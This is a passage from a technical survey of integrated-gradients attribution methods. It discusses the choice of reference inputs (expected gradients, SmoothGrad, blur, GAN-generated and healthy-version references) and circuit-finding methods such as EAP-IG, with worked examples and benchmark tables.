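Saturation also affects scores for a network's internal parts. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended IG to hidden units with a measure called conductance. For a hidden unit y, it is

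Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · dy/dα dα

The input moves from its reference value to its actual value as before, but the formula counts only the change in output that passes through the hidden unit y. Suppose y is twice the input, and the network's output is y capped at 1. At an input of 1, y is 2, and the gradient of the output with respect to y is 0 because of the cap. With a reference input of 0, the conductance of y is still 1, which is the whole output. Within any one layer, the conductances add up to the change in output.

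The evidence that the path is needed here is mixed. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters (groups of hidden units that detect one pattern) one at a time from GoogLeNet and recorded the drop in the logit. Over 100 images, the drop had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with the local gradient multiplied by the activation. They argue that removing single filters artificially favours the local gradient. In another test, they trained classifiers on a few selected filters. Average accuracy with filters chosen by conductance was 69% for five filters and 88% for twenty, compared with 57% and 84% for filters chosen by gradient times activation.

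In language models, researchers use the same idea to find the components behind a behaviour. For example, a model should complete a sentence about John handing something to Mary with "Mary". Activation patching runs the model on this prompt but replaces the activation on one internal connection with its value from a second prompt, in which a third name makes the answer unclear. The change in output measures the connection's importance. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 32,491 of these connections, so testing each one is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the difference in each activation between the two prompts by a single gradient.

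That gradient can be near zero for an important connection, just as it can for an important pixel. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore averaged it over five blends of the two prompts' word vectors, a method they call EAP-IG. The second prompt serves as the reference, and its meaning is far clearer than a black image's because the scores explain why the model answers one prompt differently from the other. However, the blends don't correspond to real sentences. And because the method multiplies an average gradient by the total difference in activation, its scores, unlike conductances, need not add up to the change in output.

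The correction is necessary for one common measure, the divergence between the model's normal output and its output after patching. This divergence has its minimum, zero, at the original prompt, so its gradient there is zero for every connection.

Hanna and colleagues then kept only the highest-scoring connections, called a circuit, and gave all the others activations from the second prompt. A circuit is faithful if the behaviour survives. Across six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from a single gradient. For matching verbs to subjects, the single gradient found no useful circuit with fewer than 1,000 connections. In the task with John and Mary, however, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 of the full behaviour, while true activation patching passed 0.8. EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the patching effects more accurately than the single gradient, but it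 was better at ranking the few dozen most important connections.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, also attribute the problem to the straight path. For one connection, they found near-zero gradients on the first and last fifths of that path. They instead built a path from gradients, much as in IG². With 97.5% of connections removed, this raised faithfulness on the names task from 62.4% to 80.1%, but the calculation took almost five times as long. The new circuits were a closer match to ones researchers had found by hand on a task about comparing years, but not clearly closer on the names task.

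In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) checked the estimates more directly by comparing them with activation patching itself. They did this for the five most important components in each of several models, integrating separately for each component. Ten-step IG cut the error from 18.1% to 3.3% on the names task in GPT-2, but only from 51.7% to 40.6% on factual questions in Gemma-2-2B. By completeness, the exact integral for one component equals its patching effect, so the remaining error must come from the coarse steps or from some mismatch between the two measurements. Coarse steps are the less likely cause, because Zhang and Wang's own correction, which uses second derivatives, left an error of 40.7% on the same questions. Integrating for each component also takes a lot of compute, which they estimate at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters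 or more.

Models with known mechanisms offer the easiest way to judge whether EAP-IG finds the right components. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten such models and limited each circuit to the size of the true one. EAP-IG's circuits gave the full model's answer at least 99.7% of the time in all ten, the best result of four methods. Circuits from a single gradient ranged from 25.8% to 99.7%. On four tasks in ordinary language models, EAP-IG was best only on the names task. Matching answers don't prove that a circuit has the right parts, but a circuit missing an essential part would be unlikely to match the full model 99.7% of the time.

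The same experiments weaken some of the earlier evidence. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large EAP-IG circuits on the four language-model tasks. In 24.4% of pairs, the circuit with the better score on a standard faithfulness measure reproduced the model's answers less well. The average loss was about 1 percentage point. Small differences in faithfulness between methods therefore mean little, though a gap as large as 62.4% versus 80.1% is harder to dismiss.

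EAP-IG's circuits also vary between runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured the overlap between two circuits for the same task as the number of connections they share divided by the number found in either. The average overlap ranged from 0.64 to 0.89, depending on the model and task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition to locate circuits.

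## What does averaging over many reference inputs change?

A better path still has to start somewhere, and a different starting point can give a different map. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed to average integrated gradients over many reference inputs drawn from a distribution D, usually the training data. IG is already an average over positions α on the line, so the two averages merge into one:

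EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))]

Here E stands for the mean over random draws of the reference x′ from D and of α from the numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. Erion and colleagues call the result expected gradients. The formula doubles as a recipe:

1. Draw a reference x′ from the training set and a random α between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient at the point a fraction α of the way from x′ to x, and multiply it, feature by feature, by x − x′.
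3. Repeat with new draws and average the products.

Each repetition costs one gradient and uses a new reference, so the method never works through any single line from end to end.

The attributions now have a different total. For any one reference, the IG scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Averaging both sides over the references gives

Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = F(x) − E[F(x′)]

The attributions therefore sum to the difference between this prediction and the mean output over the references. For one class among a thousand, that mean is small and the change hardly matters. It matters a lot for a medical network that predicts a risk of 0.30 on average and 0.35 for this patient, because the attributions sum to only 0.05.

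The output of the one-ReLU network f rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. If references are spread uniformly from 0 to 2, the half below 1 have a mean output of 0.5 and the rest have an output of 1, so the overall mean is 0.75. At x = 2, expected gradients therefore give the only feature 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, whereas IG with a reference of 0 gives it 1. Both values are correct because IG compares the input with 0, while expected gradients compare it with a range of values, half of which produce the same output as the input.

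### The blind spot moves

Erion and colleagues present averaging as a solution to the black-pixel problem, in which IG with a black reference gives black pixels no credit. A linear model is a good test of this. If F(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, the gradient for pixel i is wᵢ everywhere, and

EGᵢ(x) = wᵢ · (xᵢ − E[x′ᵢ])

Averaging IG maps over a thousand references gives exactly the same map as ordinary IG with the mean of those references as its single reference. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the references are drawn uniformly at random, that mean is mid-grey, so a mid-grey pixel scores zero however large its weight. References darker than the pixel make contributions of one sign, brighter references make contributions of the opposite sign, and they cancel. If the references are training images, a pixel scores zero when its brightness equals its average across the training set.

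The same objection applies to the simpler scheme that Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) use in *XRAI*, which averages over two references, one black and one white. They note that a pixel's distances from black and from white always add up to 1, and conclude that every pixel has an equal chance of receiving attribution. That is true of absolute distances, but IG multiplies by signed differences. In a linear model, the average of the two maps is therefore w(x − 0.5), which is again zero at mid-grey. In their example photograph of a black beetle, adding the white reference did bring out the dark body that the black reference had missed.

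Averaging can help with real networks because they aren't linear. For example, if h(x) = (x − 0.5)² and x = 0.5, the gradient is 0, and IG with the mean reference, 0.5, also gives 0. With references uniform on [0, 1], the mean output is 1/12 and the output at x = 0.5 is 0, so expected gradients give −1/12. The score is negative because any other brightness would have raised the output.

More generally, if the output is a sum of separate functions hᵢ of the individual pixels, then

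EGᵢ(x) = hᵢ(xᵢ) − E[hᵢ(x′ᵢ)]

A pixel scores zero when its contribution equals its average contribution across the reference inputs. This is reasonable for a reader who wants to know what sets the input apart from others, but it can mislead one who wants to know whether the network uses the pixel at all.

### Noise or real images?

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares three sources of random references. Uniform noise gives each pixel an independent random value. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each pixel of the input itself. The third source is training images. The article argues that because supervised learning already assumes that training and test inputs come from one distribution, the same distribution can represent a pixel whose value is unknown.

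When the reference input is a single noise image, some of its pixels match the input by chance and get no attribution, which leaves specks on the map. Averaging over many noise images removes the specks. Training images can also serve as references. They are real images, but the blends between them and the input, such as a half-and-half mix of a whale and a teapot, are not. The article tested each source of reference inputs on 1,000 correctly classified photographs by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the logit fell. With 500 samples per map, training images and uniform noise did better than most of the alternatives.

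Real data can also distort the scores. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, study the question for Shapley values, and use the example of a model that recommends hiring a mover only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. In their invented population, 90% of applicants are men and 50% are good lifters, all of them men. Write the output as x₁x₂, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a man who lifts well, references drawn from the population give 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting. If all four combinations are equally likely, each feature gets 0.375. (For this product, Shapley values and expected gradients agree.)

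The model treats its two features identically, so the 0.05 reflects how common men are among the applicants. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could easily be reassured by it. Uniform references avoid this, but Merrick and Taly warn that such references can rely so heavily on unrealistic outliers that they hide relevant behaviour. They recommend choosing references to fit a specific question, such as why this applicant succeeded when those others did not. Sarpong and Commey include the reference distribution among the assumptions a study should report alongside its map.

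A plain average also gives useful and useless references equal weight. In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compute a separate IG map for each reference. They mask pixels in the order the map ranks them and count how many it takes for the output to fall to a set fraction of its original value. References that require fewer masked pixels get more weight. On seven image classifiers, this improved the deletion score by 19% to 36% compared with equal weights.

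Some of that gain is built into the method, because the weights come from a kind of deletion test. On an overlap score, the gain was 6% to 19%. The comparison used only six references per image (black, white, two plain colours taken from the image, and two noise images), so it does not cover averages over training data. Since each image gets its own weights, the maps for two images may use different mixtures of references.

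### SmoothGrad and Gaussian references

SmoothGrad averages too, but over noisy copies of the input and without multiplying by a distance:

SGᵢ(x) = E[∂F/∂xᵢ (x + ε)]

The noise ε added to each pixel is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, although the best level depended on the image. Using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. They had no numerical test of accuracy, but they inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged the maps more coherent than those of IG or the plain gradient, especially when the object stood against a uniform background.

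For f at x = 2, let σ be 0.5, which is a quarter of the range from 0 to 2 and more than Smilkov and colleagues recommend. A noisy copy reaches the sloping part only if the noise is below −1, two standard deviations below its mean. This happens 2.3% of the time, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.02. That is a slope, while the 0.25 from expected gradients is an amount of output, but a variant that multiplies each gradient by the noisy input also gives about 0.02. Smilkov and colleagues designed SmoothGrad to smooth out gradients that fluctuate over tiny distances, which doesn't require noise large enough to cross a long flat stretch.

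Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, dispute even the calming. For a function of one variable, they expand SmoothGrad as

SG(x) ≈ F′(x) + (σ²/2) · F‴(x) + (σ⁴/8) · F⁽⁵⁾(x) + …

and conclude that the method adds higher derivatives to the gradient instead of smoothing it. The conclusion doesn't follow. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise is a Gaussian blur of the gradient by definition, and the series is simply the Taylor expansion of that blur. The expansion also assumes a smooth function. At x = 2, every derivative of f is 0, so every term of the series is 0, yet SmoothGrad gives 0.02.

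*AdaptGrad* (2024) raises the more practical problem that the noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range. A black pixel, for instance, gets an impossible negative brightness in half the copies. The paper estimates that noise from this source makes up as much as 12.6% of a SmoothGrad map, but it measures that noise by the probability of leaving the range, which does not establish how much the map is degraded.

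SmoothGrad looks like a relative of expected gradients once the references are themselves noisy copies of the input. Put x′ = x + ε. Then x − x′ = −ε, and the point a fraction α of the way from x′ to x is x + (1 − α)ε, so

EGᵢ(x) = −E[εᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ (x + (1 − α)ε)]

"Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines" derives this formula, without the minus sign, and describes the two methods as quite similar. SmoothGrad takes its gradients at the noisy copies, while expected gradients also take them at points between the copies and the input. The other difference is the multiplier, and it has larger consequences than the article suggests. In a linear model, the gradient is constant and the noise averages to zero, so expected gradients with Gaussian references give every pixel a score of zero, while SmoothGrad returns the weights. For a smooth nonlinear function, integrating by parts gives

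EGᵢ(x) = −σ² · E[(1 − α) · ∂²F/∂xᵢ² (x + (1 − α)ε)]

These expected gradients therefore measure the output's curvature, while SmoothGrad measures its slope. For f at x = 2 with σ = 0.5, expected gradients give only 0.004.

This makes a Gaussian centred on the input a strange reference distribution for dividing up a prediction, although *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) calls it a common choice. The article on baselines tested a version that cuts the noise off at the limits of the valid range. This shifts the mean reference away from the input at very dark and very bright pixels, so those pixels can get nonzero scores again. As σ grows, the distribution approaches uniform noise.

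The article also offers an untested conjecture about why averaging over noise makes maps look smooth. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a network can rely on one of them and ignore the rest. Independent noise makes these pixels less similar, which might spread the credit across all of them.

### What the sampling costs

Expected gradients converge more slowly than IG for the same number of gradient evaluations. IG spaces its steps evenly along one line, and for a smooth function its error shrinks in proportion to the number of steps. Expected gradients use random sampling, which reduces the typical error only in proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

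In the running example, a single sample for f at x = 2 is usually 0, because the gradient usually falls on the flat part, and otherwise lies between 1 and 2. The standard deviation is about 0.60. With 100 samples, the typical error of the mean is 0.06, nearly a quarter of the correct value of 0.25. With 500 samples, the error is still about 11% of the correct value, whereas IG with 100 end-point steps was only 2% off.

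Two runs on the same image will also give slightly different maps, which is one reason Kapishnikov and colleagues preferred fixed black and white references to random ones. Merrick and Taly, who work with Shapley values, report this variation by using the spread across references to compute a confidence interval for each attribution. A user can then tell whether two features really differ in score or whether the sample was too small.

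Erion and colleagues needed attributions that take little compute because they calculate them during training, where they penalise networks for undesirable maps. One sample per training step was enough, since the errors average out over many steps. A single map of a single image needs more samples because there are no later steps to average over.

Expected gradients ranked features slightly better than IG in Erion and colleagues' benchmark, which used synthetic data with correlated features. The method did better on 17 of 18 measures, usually by a few percent or less. They report a p-value of 0.00007, but their test treats the 18 measures as independent trials. All 18 are variants of one procedure, in which features are kept or removed and the gaps filled in different ways, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

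### References on the line itself

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, found a way to average over references without random sampling. They place all the references on the straight line between an initial reference x′ and the input. From a reference a fraction s of the way along, IG covers only the positions from s to 1, so the gradient at position α counts only if s is smaller than α. When s is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of that is α, and the average becomes

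PSIGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ α · ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

This is IG with weights that increase linearly from 0 at the initial reference to 1 at the input. If s has some other distribution, the weight at α is the probability that s falls below α, so the weights never decrease towards the input. The attributions add up to the output at the input minus the mean output over the references on the line. The running example is a case of this method, because its references are spread uniformly along the line from 0 to 2, and the formula again gives 0.25.

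One argument for the method is that it takes no more gradients than IG, because one weighted sum replaces the sampling. For smooth functions, its error also shrinks as fast as IG's. In the earlier *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification*, Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah (2025) had argued for adjustable weights in general. They suggest that extra weight near the input brings out the last contributions to a prediction, and that low weights can reduce the influence of parts of the line where unrealistic blends make the network erratic. For a brain-scan classifier, they used weights that grow exponentially towards the input. They describe the highlighted regions as clinically meaningful but did not compare the maps with IG's.

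Their other argument in 2026 is that the weights α reduce the variance of each attribution to a third if random noise of equal strength disturbs the gradient everywhere on the line. This is correct, and simulations on three small functions with artificial noise reproduced it. But the weights also halve the contribution of a constant gradient, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58%, so the signal becomes weaker relative to the noise. Lower variance alone is not an improvement, since halving every IG score would cut the variance to a quarter without changing the ratio of signal to noise.

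The weights help when the output rises mostly near the input, because they keep the signal there and suppress noise from the rest of the path. For f, the output rises in the first half of the path, so the weights cut the signal to a quarter.

The climb also comes early in the image classifiers that Miglani and colleagues measured. For Inception-v3, 90% of the climb is over by α = 0.28 on average, so Path-Sampled IG would give that stretch an average weight of 0.14 and the rest of the line 0.64. Split IG does nearly the opposite, dropping the rest of the line because it is noisier and less faithful. In one example, Walker and colleagues judged by eye that the gradients at α = 0.02 alone gave an excellent explanation, but Path-Sampled IG would multiply those gradients by 0.02.

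*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* does not discuss saturation, and its experiments include no trained network. Its weights might suit a network like the molecule-screening network, whose output flattened only in the last tenth of the path. Existing measurements are evidence against using them for photographs.

### The background objection

References from the training set have drawn a different criticism. According to Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, expected gradients often overrate irrelevant background. A plausible explanation is that the method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the difference between the input and the reference. With a black reference, that difference is small across a dark background, so the background gets little credit, whatever the network does with it. Randomly chosen photographs differ from the input nearly everywhere,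 so nearly every background pixel can receive credit.

To fix this, they draw the references from images that the network treats like the input. They run the network on the whole training set, cluster the images by their logits, and take references only from the input's own cluster. They scored the maps on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with 20 gradients per map for IG, expected gradients and their own method. A better map scores higher on the insertion test, which adds the highest-scoring pixels first, and lower on the deletion test.

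| | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| IG, black reference | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| References from the input's cluster | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

Expected gradients beat IG in all four columns, so they ranked pixels better than IG did with a black reference, whatever their effect on the background. The cluster references clearly improve on expected gradients for insertion, but barely for deletion. The plain gradient scores best in the last column.

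The evidence for the objection is a set of example maps that highlight areas outside the object. "Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines" had already warned against judging maps this way, which is the closest thing to a reply. It describes a network trained on altered MNIST digits, in which the brightness of a patch in the top left corner gives away the class, and the network is over 99% accurate. An edge detector produces an attractive outline of the digit, while expected gradients highlight the corner. Removing the patch confirms that the network relies on it, so highlighting the background was correct in this case. Nobody has shown whether the networks used the background in Yang and colleagues' photographs, so the dispute remains unsettled.

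Sampling error may explain some of the stray credit too. Twenty random samples give only a rough average, and expected gradients improved when Yang and colleagues used more samples. They suggest that a larger sample is more likely to include images similar to the input, but a simpler explanation is that averaging over more samples reduces noise.

Local references also risk bringing saturation back. Yang and colleagues want attributions to depend only on which linear piece of the network contains the input, so that two inputs on the same piece get scores in the same proportions. For f at x = 2, that piece is flat, so local references would give 0, as the single reference at 1.5 did. Yang and colleagues expect a large enough set of neighbours to differ sufficiently from the input to avoid this. Their clusters are broad, with only nine for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34 to cover a thousand classes.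 This probably helps against saturation, but it makes the references far less local than the argument requires.

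## What do blurred and optimised reference inputs add?

A reference made from the input can stay much closer to it than a randomly drawn photograph does. The simplest method is to blur the input, which removes detail but keeps the broad layout of colours. Other methods search for a reference that meets a stated condition, such as the model predicting a different class for it.

### The blurred reference

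*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes blurring as an intuitive way to represent missing information, but warns that it favours fine detail. Blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so the pixel stays close to its reference value and gets little credit.

A row of four pixels with one edge shows the effect. To blur it, replace each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, repeating the end pixels where a neighbour is missing:

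| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred reference | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Suppose the network adds up the four brightness values. Every gradient is 1, so the last row of the table is also the IG map. It marks only the edge, although the network does not detect edges. The scores add up to 0 because blurring left the total brightness at 2. A black reference would have given scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1.

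A wider blur reduces the bias. As the blur grows, all four reference pixels approach 0.5 and the scores approach −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the smooth regions get credit again. But by then the reference is almost a single colour and, as with any single-colour reference, pixels of that colour get almost no credit.

*GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) reports the edge bias for a classifier that tells apples from oranges. Saliency maps made with blurred references tended to highlight only the outlines of the fruit. Because apples and oranges are both round, the researchers expected the network to rely on colour, but they did not check that it does.

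The article on baselines also tests a reference far from the input. Each pixel is set to the valid value farthest from its current one, so every pixel differs from the reference. The result resembles a photographic negative, which still contains a lot of information about the object and so represents its absence poorly.

### Blurring as a path

With a blurred reference, ordinary IG fades from the blurred image to the sharp one. The image halfway along is an equal mix of the two, so even the finest details are already there at half strength. Blur IG, which Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, introduced, sharpens the image gradually instead. If L(α) is the input at blur level α, the attribution of pixel i is

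BlurIGᵢ = ∫ ∂F/∂Lᵢ · ∂Lᵢ/∂α dα, from α = ∞ to α = 0

In practice, Blur IG's integral starts at an image blurred enough to remove all information. The attributions add up to the network's output for the input minus its output for this blurred image, so the blurred image still acts as a reference, although Xu and colleagues say that the method does away with one. For the network that adds up brightness, Blur IG gives exactly the same scores as IG from the same starting image, because the path makes no difference in a linear network.

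Xu and colleagues justify the blur path by arguing that it only destroys structure. If a change to the image adds something, the score may change because the network has detected a new object. Under Gaussian blur, no bright spot gets brighter and no dark spot gets darker, and a theorem from image processing shows that it is the only blur that has this property, works alike in all directions and treats all scales alike. Fading to black makes dark spots darker, and fading to random noise adds new spots, which Xu and colleagues blame for stray marks around a starfish in one of their noise-based maps. However, the theorem is about images, so it doesn't guarantee that a network will never mistake a blurred object for something else.

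Blur IG also shows the level of detail at which the network recognises an object. For a steel arch bridge, most of the attribution built up while the width of the blur fell from 6 to 3. For a Maltese dog, it built up between 3 and 0, presumably because telling dog breeds apart takes fine detail. For a carton of eggnog, Blur IG highlighted the label, while IG with a noise reference highlighted the top of the container. The network classified similar containers without the label as water jugs, which supports the Blur IG map, though only for this one prediction.

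The method inherits the preference for edges. Gaussian blur obeys the diffusion equation

∂L/∂α = ¼ ∇²L

where ∇²L, the Laplacian, measures how far a pixel differs from its surroundings. Blur IG therefore multiplies each gradient by the output of a classic edge detector. A pixel inside a smooth region gets credit only at levels of blur coarse enough to bring in an edge from elsewhere. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports that Blur IG's maps do tend to follow the outlines of objects.

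Spectral IG, that paper's method, also adds coarse content before fine content, but without blurring. By default, it starts from black. It uses singular value decomposition to express the difference between input and reference as a sum of simple patterns, ranked by strength. In photographs, the strong patterns usually hold broad shapes and the weak ones hold texture and noise. By default, the strongest pattern fades in over the first 40% of the path, a pattern half as strong fades in between 30% and 70%, and the weakest fades in over the last 40%.

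The paper also compares three references on 500 ImageNet images with the network ResNet-18. The score is the result of an insertion test minus that of a deletion test, so higher is better:

| Reference | IG | Guided IG | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Mean colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred input | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

Blurring the reference nearly doubled the score of ordinary IG. It was not the best choice for the other two methods, so the table doesn't support a general preference for blur. The methods differ a lot with a black reference and very little with a blurred one, which suggests that a better path mostly compensates for a bad starting point. In the paper's main comparison, Blur IG scored 0.312 on the same network, hardly more than ordinary IG with a blurred reference. The blur settings may have differed, but most of Blur IG's advantage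 over ordinary IG could well come from its starting point.

Spectral IG's ordering suits images in particular. In a pilot study on text, the method came close to ordinary IG only with settings that make the two methods' paths nearly the same.

### The nearest input of another class

Someone who sees a network label a digit 0 may want to know why it did not choose 6. For this question, Shih and colleagues use as the reference the nearest realistic image that the network would label 6. In general, they look for the image x′ that minimises

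‖x − x′‖ − log R(x′) − log Sₜ(x′)

where R(x′) is the probability that the image is realistic and Sₜ(x′) is the network's probability for the other class, t. The three terms keep the reference close to the input, realistic, and in the right class.

GANMEX approximates the search with a generative adversarial network (GAN). One network, the generator, learns to alter images, and another learns to tell the altered images from real ones. GANMEX uses the classifier under study to classify each altered image. For the 0, the generator keeps the C-shaped stroke that both digits share and redraws the rest, so the shared stroke gets almost no credit.

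One could instead keep a black reference and explain the difference between the two class scores. Shih and colleagues object that the score for 6 probably stays near zero along the whole path from the black image to the image of the 0, so the map would hardly depend on which other class the user chooses. Their maps with black references indeed barely changed with the target class.

For a numerical test, the researchers used images made by pasting objects onto background scenes, and treated each pairing of object and scene as a class. If two classes share a scene, credit should go to the object, and if they share an object, it should go to the scene. They divided the average size of the scores in the shared region by the average size in the region that differs, so a lower ratio is better. When the objects differed, the ratio was 0.46 for GANMEX and 0.71 for a black reference. When the scenes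 differed, it was 1.03 for GANMEX and 2.44 for the black reference.

That is a large improvement, but a ratio above 1 means the object still got slightly more credit per pixel than the scene, even though only the scene distinguished the two classes. Expected gradients with references drawn from the target class scored 0.61 and 1.07, so for scenes, random examples did almost as well as the GAN.

Shih and colleagues also replaced a digit classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another. With a black reference, IG's maps still showed the shape of the digit. With GANMEX references, the maps broke up, as they should if they depend on what the classifier has learned. The researchers then trained a GAN with its own class predictor in place of the classifier. Its references looked similar to GANMEX's, but neither they nor the maps changed much when the classifier's weights became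 random. Such a map may look convincing while mostly reflecting what the GAN, rather than the classifier, has learned about a digit.

### A point where the network is undecided

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, place the reference on the decision boundary, which for two classes is where each has a probability of 0.5. The reference should also lie among the training data and be the boundary point nearest to the input. The map then shows which features move the model's prediction from undecided to the input's class.

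Their algorithm, Informed Baseline Search, starts from a sample and checks which class the network predicts. It picks a random training example of the other class and moves towards it, taking larger steps the further the probability is from 0.5. It repeats this until the probability reaches 0.5. The user runs the search many times to collect boundary points, then takes the nearest one. The researchers prove that a step has zero length only on the boundary, but this doesn't guarantee that the search gets there, especially if the user chooses to shrink the steps over time.

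On two artificial data sets with two features each, the points found by the search fell on the boundary drawn by SplineCAM, which computes it exactly. The results also matched those of DeepView, a method for visualising boundaries, on data with three features and on artificial brain images. These tests confirm that the search finds the boundary. The main evidence for the maps is that the nearest boundary point gave only positive attributions, while more distant points gave both positive and negative ones.

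However, the positive signs mostly follow from geometry. At the nearest boundary point, the gradient and the line to the input are both perpendicular to the boundary, so they point the same way. For example, if a network has the logit x₁ + x₂ and the input is (3, −1), the nearest boundary point is (2, −2). With that point as the reference input, IG divides the logit of 2 equally, giving 1 to each feature. The point (0, 0) is also on the boundary, and using it gives attributions of 3 and −1. If zero is a meaningful neutral value, the negative score is informative because x₂ does count against the class, which the attributions from the nearest point don't show.

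Morasso and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only IG, and only on artificial data. Whether their reference inputs give more accurate maps for real networks is unknown.

### A healthy version of the same patient

In medicine, a reference without any signal can look like the disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of manometry, which records pressure in the oesophagus. Some disorders appear as an absence of the normal pressure pattern. With a reference of zeros, the diseased region barely differs from the reference, so it gets almost no credit.

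They propose that the reference should have a near-zero score for the disease, be a plausible medical image, and be close to the patient's own image. A healthy version of the patient's image would meet all three conditions, and the map would show how the two differ. If they differed only in the diseased pixels, IG would assign exactly zero attribution to every other pixel.

Two generative models produced the healthy versions. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image into a short list of numbers, changes them until the classifier predicts a healthy patient, and turns them back into an image. A diffusion model adds noise to the image, then removes it in a way that favours healthy images, without using the classifier.

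Geiger and colleagues compared the maps with outlines of the diseased regions. The table gives the share of attribution that fell outside the outlines, so lower is better:

| Reference | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blurred input | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Training images (expected gradients) | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Healthy version, VAE | 72% | 88% | 61% |
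| Healthy version, diffusion | 75% | 85% | 60% |

The healthy versions did best overall, although on chest X-rays blurring did slightly better than the VAE. Drawing the references only from healthy people's images barely improved on ordinary expected gradients, so matching the reference to the patient does seem to matter. Even the best reference for chest X-rays left 85% of the attribution outside the diseased region.

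A map with a large share outside the outline may still be correct, because the network may use other parts of the image. To test this, Geiger and colleagues took the maps made with a reference of zeros and erased every score outside the outlines. The resulting maps did poorly in ablation tests on all three data sets. Either the networks rely partly on pixels outside the outlines or the replaced pixels disrupt the networks, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

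The first possibility would be a serious problem for the method. Suppose a network has learned to recognise a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray because that hospital treats many sick patients. A good healthy version of the X-ray would keep the label, so the label would get no credit and the map would look medically sensible. A doctor might want a healthy reference to see how the network judges the lung, but it is a bad choice for checking whether the network uses the lung at all.

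### A reference defined by the output

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, don't specify an image in advance. Their reference is a prediction with no preference, in which each of C classes has a probability of 1/C. The method works in three stages:

1. Plan a route from the current prediction to the uniform one. The square roots of the probabilities place each prediction on a sphere, and the route is the shortest arc between the two points. With two classes, the point halfway between 0.9 and 0.5 is 0.72.
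2. Change the image in small steps so that the network's predictions roughly follow this route.
3. Integrate the gradient of the class's logit along the resulting series of images.

With an optimised reference input, the map shows which pixels account for the difference in the logit between the input and an image for which the network gives every class the same probability. The size of that difference isn't fixed, because a uniform prediction requires all the logits to be equal but doesn't determine their value. The optimisation may also stop before the prediction is uniform, in which case the attributions are relative to the image it reached.

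The researchers compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet networks. Their main measure is an insertion test that also measures how well the sizes of the scores match the changes in the network's confidence. FRInGe had the highest average on five of the six networks. For ResNet-18, it scored 0.597, against 0.577 for Blur IG and 0.443 for IG, though the margins of error for FRInGe and Blur IG overlap. On the plain insertion test, which mainly measures how well the pixels are ranked, Blur IG led with 0.563 and FRInGe scored 0.492. Both tests fill in missing pixels with blur, which may favour Blur IG.

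### What the search can get wrong

An optimiser that only has to change a prediction may find an adversarial input, which looks unchanged to a person. For example, suppose a linear network takes the 150,528 inputs of a colour photograph and weights each by 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting every input by 1/255 of the brightness range, in whichever direction lowers the logit, reduces the logit by about 5.9 without visibly changing the image. If the shifted image is the reference, IG gives every input the same score of about 0.00004, so the map is flat even though the attributions add up correctly.

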